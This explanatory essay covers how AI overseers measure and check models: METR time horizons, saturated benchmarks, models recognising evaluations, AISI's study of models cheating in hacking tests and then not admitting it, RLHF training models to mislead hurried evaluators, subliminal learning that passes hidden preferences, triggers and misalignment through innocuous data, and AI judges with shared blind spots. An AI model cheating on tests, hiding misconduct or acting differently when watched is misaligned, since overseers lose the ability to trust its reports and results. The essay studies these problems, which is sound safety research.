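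The best argument for overseeing models by reading their chains of thought is that models need them for hard problems. If a model can't reach the answer without writing out intermediate results, the text is part of the calculation, and an overseer can learn something about that calculation by reading it, even if the text leaves out a good deal. Barez and colleagues accept this for some tasks, but point out that models can sometimes solve more problems just by producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, so part of the benefit of a long chain of thought may come from the extra computation rather than the content of the text. The argument also applies to fewer tasks as models get better at solving hard problems without written working.

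A chain of thought can help an overseer even if it is not a complete explanation. An overseer looking for sabotage needs the model to mention its plan only once. But to rule out a hidden cue, the overseer needs every important cause to appear, and there is little reason to expect that given how often models fail to mention even obvious hints.

The hints in these experiments were also relatively easy to check for, because the researchers had planted them and knew what an admission would look like. It is harder to check for a cue that people can't detect. If a model diagnosed a patient partly from traces of the hospital's image compression, its reasoning might list only the symptoms a doctor would expect. Readers would have no reason to suspect an omission, and the model might be no more able to describe the cue than Claude was to describe how it added numbers.

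## Observations of frontier models under test

Tracing how a model does one small sum can take an expert hours. Organisations that test frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, therefore mostly give them hard tasks and compare the results with what people can do. The best-known comparison measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it.

### Human time as a unit of difficulty

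METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted a scale that could compare models of very different ability, because each new benchmark soon becomes too easy. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then have a model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the researchers expect the model to complete with 50% probability.

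METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon comes from fitting a logistic curve to the model's results. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and k = 1.

| Human time for the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours |
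|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

The people METR times are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions as the model and have never seen the project. METR thinks its times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who already knew the code would.

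Unfamiliarity slows people down in ways that may not affect a model. METR reports that AI agents (models that take actions, such as running programs) are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go, and they "need to look up fewer things".

The made-up tasks below both take a person four hours.

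| Task | Reading and looking things up | Working out what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Move a program to an unfamiliar library | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Find a subtle fault in a short program | 30 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

Suppose a model already knows the library, reads code almost instantly and can manage about two hours' worth of human reasoning. It completes the first task and fails the second. If half of all four-hour tasks are like the first, the model's horizon is about four hours. That is correct by definition, but anyone who took it to mean four hours' worth of reasoning would overestimate the model. Someone who knew only about the two-hour limit would underestimate the length of the tasks it can complete.

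METR's results for GPT-5 show that the time people need for a task leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured all the difficulty, the model would have had a similar chance of success on each. Memory may account for some of the difference, but the tasks also vary in topic and messiness.

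Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be because people spend the extra minutes on the 2-to-30-minute tasks doing things that add almost no difficulty for a model, such as typing or checking a manual. To test this, researchers would have to record how people spent their time.

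By design, METR's horizon measure also excludes one of the models' advantages, how much they can read. METR counts only tasks that many workers couldn't easily split among themselves. Finding one fact in ten million words would take one person months, but METR wouldn't call it a long task because a team could divide up the text.

### What the horizon does not mean, and the latest values

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in two hours. In January 2026 one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On one set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should reflect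 the hours an engineer needs, didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

In the same article, METR warns against handing AI every task shorter than the horizon, because AI fails half its attempts at tasks as long as the horizon, and some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR also rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI take over all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

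The table shows how imprecise the recent values are. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an evaluation in which rule-breaking counts as failure (METR, 2026). The last row relies on a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
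|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, newer tasks | about a working week | not given |

Claude Opus 4.5's value comes from an earlier set of about 170 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested on a larger set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable. METR (2026) also found in March that using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

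*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, uses much longer tasks. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. This is understandable, because paying experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and very expensive, but the scale now rests largely on people's guesses about how long the tasks would take people.

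The rate at which time horizons improve is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. In its January update of the task set, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, and Faisal reports 3.6 months from the November update. A steady trend doesn't show which component abilities are improving, because better recall and better reasoning would both lengthen the horizon.

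The November update also included a few tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none useful. Models are improving at this task, though, as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier were clearly below it. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

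Other comparisons also suggest that models do worse on real work than benchmarks imply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. Faisal also reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, based on data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam estimated 80% horizons on real work of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, whereas extrapolating METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. I wouldn't rely on those ratios, because the companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's, but the gap is in the same direction as the one Hong found.

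Part of the gap may come from training. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they do so extensively. METR acknowledges in its January article that it is hard to design a gradable task that doesn't overestimate performance on real work at least somewhat. A person who can do a week's programming can probably also judge whether a proposed experiment is worth running. Training on gradable tasks may give a model the first ability without the second.

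### When everyone scores near 100%

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles. At such scores, a test can no longer measure how much better the model is than people, or how much better the next model is.

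Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the solver's ability minus the difficulty of the questions.

| Lead, d | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3 |
| 6 | 99.75 |
| 9 | 99.99 |

The step from 6 to 9 is as large as the step from 3 to 6, but it adds only about a quarter of a mark. A few faulty answers in the marking scheme would hide that gain. If two of the 100 official answers are wrong, a flawless solver scores 98, while a person who makes the same two mistakes as the examiner scores 100. METR has the same difficulty with very reliable models. In its January article, it estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

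The problem is worse when people write the answer key. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines researchers in 1970 who have grandmasters grade the moves of chess programs. This would have worked for decades but started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. People avoided the problem in chess by letting programs play one another.

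Medicine has no such contest. If a model finds a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, the marker records a false alarm. The patient's later diagnosis would show that the model was right, but only if somebody went back to check. When a model recommends a treatment that doctors think is wrong, they won't give it, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Manheim concludes that in most fields people won't know when AI becomes superhuman. That seems too pessimistic for fields where results can be checked even if people couldn't have produced them, such as mathematics, which he also treats as an exception. But his argument is hard to answer for judgements that only experts can mark.

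### Asking what a test measures

Longer tasks let a test measure higher levels of ability, but they don't show which abilities a score reflects. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. They found common weaknesses in how the articles defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

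The review recommends, among other things, that test designers define the ability, separate it from other skills that affect the score, check for contamination and analyse the errors. It assesses how well designers justified their tests. A badly justified test may still measure the right thing, so the review doesn't show how wrong the scores are.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, offer a partial remedy. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including several kinds of reasoning, knowledge of different subjects and the amount of work. A language model rates each question on every scale. The researchers then measure how a model's success rate falls as the demand on a scale rises, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR does with the time tasks take humans.

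Suppose a model has level 5 in scientific knowledge and level 2 in logical reasoning. A question that demands level 4 knowledge and level 1 reasoning should be easy for it, and one that demands level 1 knowledge and level 4 reasoning should be hard. An ordinary benchmark would give each question one mark and add up the marks. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to use the 18 ratings to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, it predicted better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially on new kinds of task.

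The scales have no fixed top, which helps with the ceiling problem. One of them rates how unusual a question is, so it may also capture some of the benefit of memorised answers. But the ratings describe what a question appears to demand, which depends on how the rater expects someone to solve it. A question that requires level 4 reasoning from a person may require only recall from a model that has seen the problem before. To that extent, the ratings still depend on the same-strategy assumption. The profile is still better than a single score, because if a model keeps succeeding where its profile predicts failure, testers have a reason to check whether it is solving the questions another way.

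### Suspicion, detection and changed behaviour

All these measurements assume that a model behaves under test as it would in use, but it could behave differently if it recognises the test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first comparison of how well models and people recognise tests, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked models and people which came from evaluations and which from real use.

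The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. People had 0.92, so the ability was not yet superhuman. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. When asked what an evaluation was testing for, models did far better than chance.

Because that experiment asked for a judgement, it doesn't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody has raised the subject. The monitorability report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides evidence on this for late 2026. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

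The 96% figure does not show how well the model can tell tests from ordinary conversations, because every run behind it was a test. A model that also raised the possibility of being tested in 96% of ordinary conversations would produce the same figure as one that raised it in only 5% of them. The first model's suspicion would give no indication of whether it was being tested, while the second model would be very good at telling the difference.

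If tests are rare, even the second model's suspicions would usually be wrong. If one session in 1,000 is a test, then in 100,000 sessions it would correctly suspect about 96 tests and wrongly suspect about 4,995 sessions with real users, so about 2% of its suspicions would be right. A model that behaved better whenever it was suspicious would therefore also behave better with thousands of real users, though its average behavior would still be better in tests than in use.

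A model's failure to mention testing is just as hard to interpret. Models often don't mention hints that changed their answers, so a model may also have recognised a test without mentioning it.

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers need to keep the task the same and change only what the model believes about being watched. OpenAI ran a test close to this, and 凤凰网 reports that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitoring program was watching. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than remarks about being tested, however many there are. But it doesn't show that the agents would have detected the monitor without being told, or that they behaved better or worse.

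| What testers want to know | What they have to compare |
|---|---|
| How often does the model voice suspicion? | Nothing, since they can count mentions in test runs |
| Can it detect tests? | Its suspicion in tests and in real use |
| Does suspicion change what it does? | The same task with and without signs of a test |

In the 2025 comparison, models had not overtaken people at recognising tests, but those models are now old. If later models recognise tests by cues their testers can't see, making a test look realistic to people won't be enough to hide it from the models.

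### Breaking the rules of the test

A model can also get a high score by reward hacking. AISI uses the broader term "cheating", which it defines as reaching the goal by an unintended route, either by going outside the scope of the task or by doing something the rules forbid. Its July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, examined tests in which a model has to hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

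A second language model read each run, including the actions and any reasoning, and marked rule-breaking. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. It may still have missed some cases, so the reported rates of rule-breaking are lower bounds. The rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, each from 475 runs.

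| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the difference between the first and last rows is too large to be chance, but the difference between the second and third could easily be. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to reach AISI's systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

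When AISI asked the models afterwards about prohibited or suspicious actions, they didn't reliably mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin interprets this as a refusal to admit wrongdoing. AISI more cautiously allows that some models may have misunderstood what the rules permitted. The chain of thought often didn't discuss the rule-breaking either, though in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

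AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, did find several cases where models had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks when it searched its old transcripts.

Even cheating that testers detect can ruin a measurement, because there is no obviously right way to score it. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, a model that solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two would score 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the testers discard those five runs.

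| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of the three measurements robust. The first probably underestimates what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The last measures both programming skill and skill at finding flaws in tests. The second skill is itself a component ability, and it may be the more important one for anyone worried about cyberattacks. METR instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

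Cheating rates also depend on the test. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same supporting software, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect the rate. The rates in AISI's table therefore describe behavior on its tasks, and Mythos Preview's 7.8% is not a reliable guide to how often it would cheat when managing someone's files.

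AISI's observations show that all five models break rules without prompting, and they give a minimum rate for those tests, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause. AISI saw no clear relation between capability and cheating, and thinks that training methods matter more, but five models from two developers differ in far too many ways to settle that. Testers could learn more by giving one model the same task with clearer rules, or by comparing versions of a model that differ in a single stage of training.

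A lower rate of misbehaviour would not necessarily be good news either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it. If a monitor flags attempted cheating in 2% of the next model's runs, that rate alone won't show whether the developer trained the model better or the model learned to avoid detection.

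## Experiments with human and AI overseers

Researchers can study overseers directly by having people or AI systems judge work of known quality and counting their mistakes. Researchers usually create the overseer's disadvantage artificially, such as by setting a tight time limit or planting a preference in a model.

### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the language model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. If the raters approve of some kinds of wrong answers, the language model can learn to produce more of them.

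*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks, using models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed every official test (34 on average).

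Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes just to read it. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

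The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on users' comparisons of chatbot replies from a public website. For the programming task, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest checks. This resembled how evaluators worked in a pilot study, where they mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program.

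| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

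After RLHF, the models invented more believable statistics and quotations, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were more tangled, so the students had trouble following the code and relied on their own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official checks. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models were correct more often and misled the evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

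These models had no superhuman skill at reading or programming. People working without a time limit had written the answer key for the reading task, so people could find the right answers. The models had learned to get past a quick check. The experiment used a time limit in place of a real gap in ability, and it can't show how an expert with a whole day would do against a much stronger model.

### The dispute over the set-up

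In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

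The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model, a chain of thought and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The reward hacking had disappeared even though text was still missing, which counts against their claim at one point that the missing text was the sole cause of the original reward hacking.

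Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting long texts is common in RLHF, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it. That situation is reasonable to study, but their paper had presented its training as standard practice without mentioning that texts were cut or that the story was withheld.

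The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. So the original results are still decent evidence that training with a reward that doesn't depend on whether answers are true can produce answers that fool hurried people, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this.

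Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models. A method that catches planted misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour that arises some other way. This matters for the next group of experiments, in which researchers planted nearly all the misbehaviour.

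### A preference hidden in numbers

Wen and colleagues' evaluators could have found the mistakes with more time, but in subliminal learning the text contains no mistake to find. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to produce sequences of numbers.
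3. Throw out any output that refers to owls.
4. Train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Cloud and colleagues also trained a teacher to be broadly misaligned. Its number sequences made the student misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

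The preference passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A theorem explains part of the reason. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, starting from weights it shares with the student. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight does. On any input, however unrelated to owls, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

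η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student is following the teacher, multiply the two changes together weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student's first step goes partly in the teacher's direction, unless the outputs don't reflect the teacher's change at all, in which case the student doesn't move.

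A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can transfer a preference. Its preference for owls is a + b, and it writes the number 2a − b.

| | a | b | Liking for owls | Number written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, trained to like owls | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student, trained to copy the number | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The student has seen only the number 0.1, yet it now likes owls a tenth as much as the teacher does. Training on the number has this effect only on a model wired like the teacher. A different model might like owls by the same formula but write the number b − 2a. Training it to write 0.1 would move its weights a and b to −0.04 and 0.02, and it would like owls less than before.

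*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers a first step near the shared start and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the alignment throughout training in a small image classifier and found that it stayed weakly positive and helped cause the transfer.

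Their classifier is a variant of the cleanest demonstration of the effect, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, but its network also has some untrained spare outputs. The student learns only to copy those outputs, and only on images of random noise. It then recognises real digits much better than chance, provided it started from the teacher's initial weights. Li and colleagues derive a part of the alignment that persists over many steps, though other parts of the update can work against it.

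The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour but its weights stayed the same. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and a student trained on the resulting numbers learns to make a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Removing the learned shift from a trained student eliminated over half of its preference, so the explanation is good but incomplete.

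It also accounts for some failures. Neither adding the shift directly to the model nor training it on the numbers made it prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Different models represent the same idea with different shifts, which would explain why a Qwen student learns nothing about owls from GPT-4.1's numbers.

### What gets through, and when

Numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased statements about topics such as microscopes and software. A second model rejected any paraphrase that altered the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to dolphins. Training a student model on the remaining paraphrases still raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was almost as large (18.1 points) when the sentences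 insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the result for owls could have been due to chance.

A student model can pick up skills as well as preferences from a teacher model's unrelated answers. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a text, which the original model did correctly 27.3% of the time. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a similar test, training on the original model's own answers made no difference, so the improvement came from the teacher.

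Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on the teacher's numbers, answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's. An overseer who didn't test women's names would have found nothing wrong. Dubiński and colleagues also used a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

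The students never fully matched their teachers, and the training method mattered a good deal. In the French experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. A version that used only the text needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights in the usual way. Transfer did appear when they trained a small set of added weights, a cheaper method that many developers use, but only with certain training algorithms.

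The signal is also fragile in some respects. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that earlier work found that shuffling the numbers in each response destroys it. The same-base condition, however, has an exception. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to select pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an existing collection so that they carry a chosen trait, and that trait does transfer to different models. Someone has to select the pairs for that purpose, so this result is more relevant to deliberate tampering than to accidents.

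A statistician with enough of the numbers may detect a pattern that a reader would miss, so the claim that "no overseer can see it" also needs qualifying. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) compared tens of thousands of answers from teacher models with and without a preference. They found that a slug-loving model wrote 8 as the second digit slightly more often than a model without the preference. When they banned that 8, the model began to overuse 3 as the third digit. Across two small models, 16 traits and six formats, a ban brought out a new pattern in 102 of 192 combinations.

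When they banned all digits, a teacher model with a preference for snails wrote "Snail" over and over. When they banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they banned those letters, it wrote "snill" and "snip". Filtering does help, since their widest ban cut the transfer to about a quarter. But an overseer who finds and removes one cue can't assume that the rest of the data is clean, and may not find even the first cue without a neutral version of the teacher.

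In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave a teacher model one strong trait and trained a student model almost entirely on the teacher's output. The results show that such signals exist and that careful reading won't reveal them, but not how much of this happens when a developer mixes data from many sources and nobody has planted a trait.

### AI judges

*Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review to conclude that the foundations of current AI oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. Developers already use models to judge other models because people are slow and expensive, and a model may detect things that people can't.

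A model acting as judge isn't necessarily better at detecting hidden signals. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), GPT-4.1 searched training data from a Qwen teacher and removed references to the teacher's favourite animal. The student still picked up the preference in all eight kinds of task tested. GPT-4.1 comes from a different model family, so it may have lacked the internal structure needed to detect the signal. But a judge from the same family wouldn't necessarily do better. The student in the owl experiment had the right structure and absorbed the preference from the numbers, but it may not have been able to identify the preference in them.

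A judge can also cause problems by passing its own preferences to the student it scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote invented words or numbers and learned only from a judge's scores. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that the researchers had made to prefer a particular animal, such as elephants. A second student had a judge that preferred a different animal. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, animals and format, each student's preferences clearly shifted towards its own judge's animal, relative to the other student's preferences.

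A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and few sampled answers changed. The students were also very small models, and the score was the likelihood the judge assigned to the text, whereas many AI judges write out a verdict. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, which is one reason to use an unrelated judge.

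### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

An unrelated developer doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

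The formula subtracts expected agreement because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Expected agreement is how often two models would agree if they were as accurate as the real ones but erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means that the real pair agree no more often than this, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree.

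Take 100 questions with four options each, and two models that each get 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 questions. Both are wrong on 4, and choose the same wrong option on a third of those, so the expected agreement is about 65.3%. Now suppose that they give the same wrong answer to 15 questions and each gets 5 others wrong alone. They are then both right on 75 and agree on 90, which gives

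κ = (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.71

Suppose the second model checks the first and raises an alarm whenever it disagrees.

| Pair of models | κ | First model's errors | Errors with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 20 | about 1.3 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.71 | 20 | 15 |

Both checkers are right 80% of the time, so their accuracy alone wouldn't show that one misses more than ten times as many errors. Adding a third model that tends to miss the same errors would hardly help, but agreement among three models would look more convincing than agreement between two.

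The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on that question is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its probabilities.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They calculated κ separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order.

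All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. This is partly because better models both deserve higher marks and resemble good judges more closely. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was weaker but still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Shared mistakes can produce such a correlation without any favoritism, because a judge that has no answer key and makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer as correct.

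They then grouped 130 models by accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

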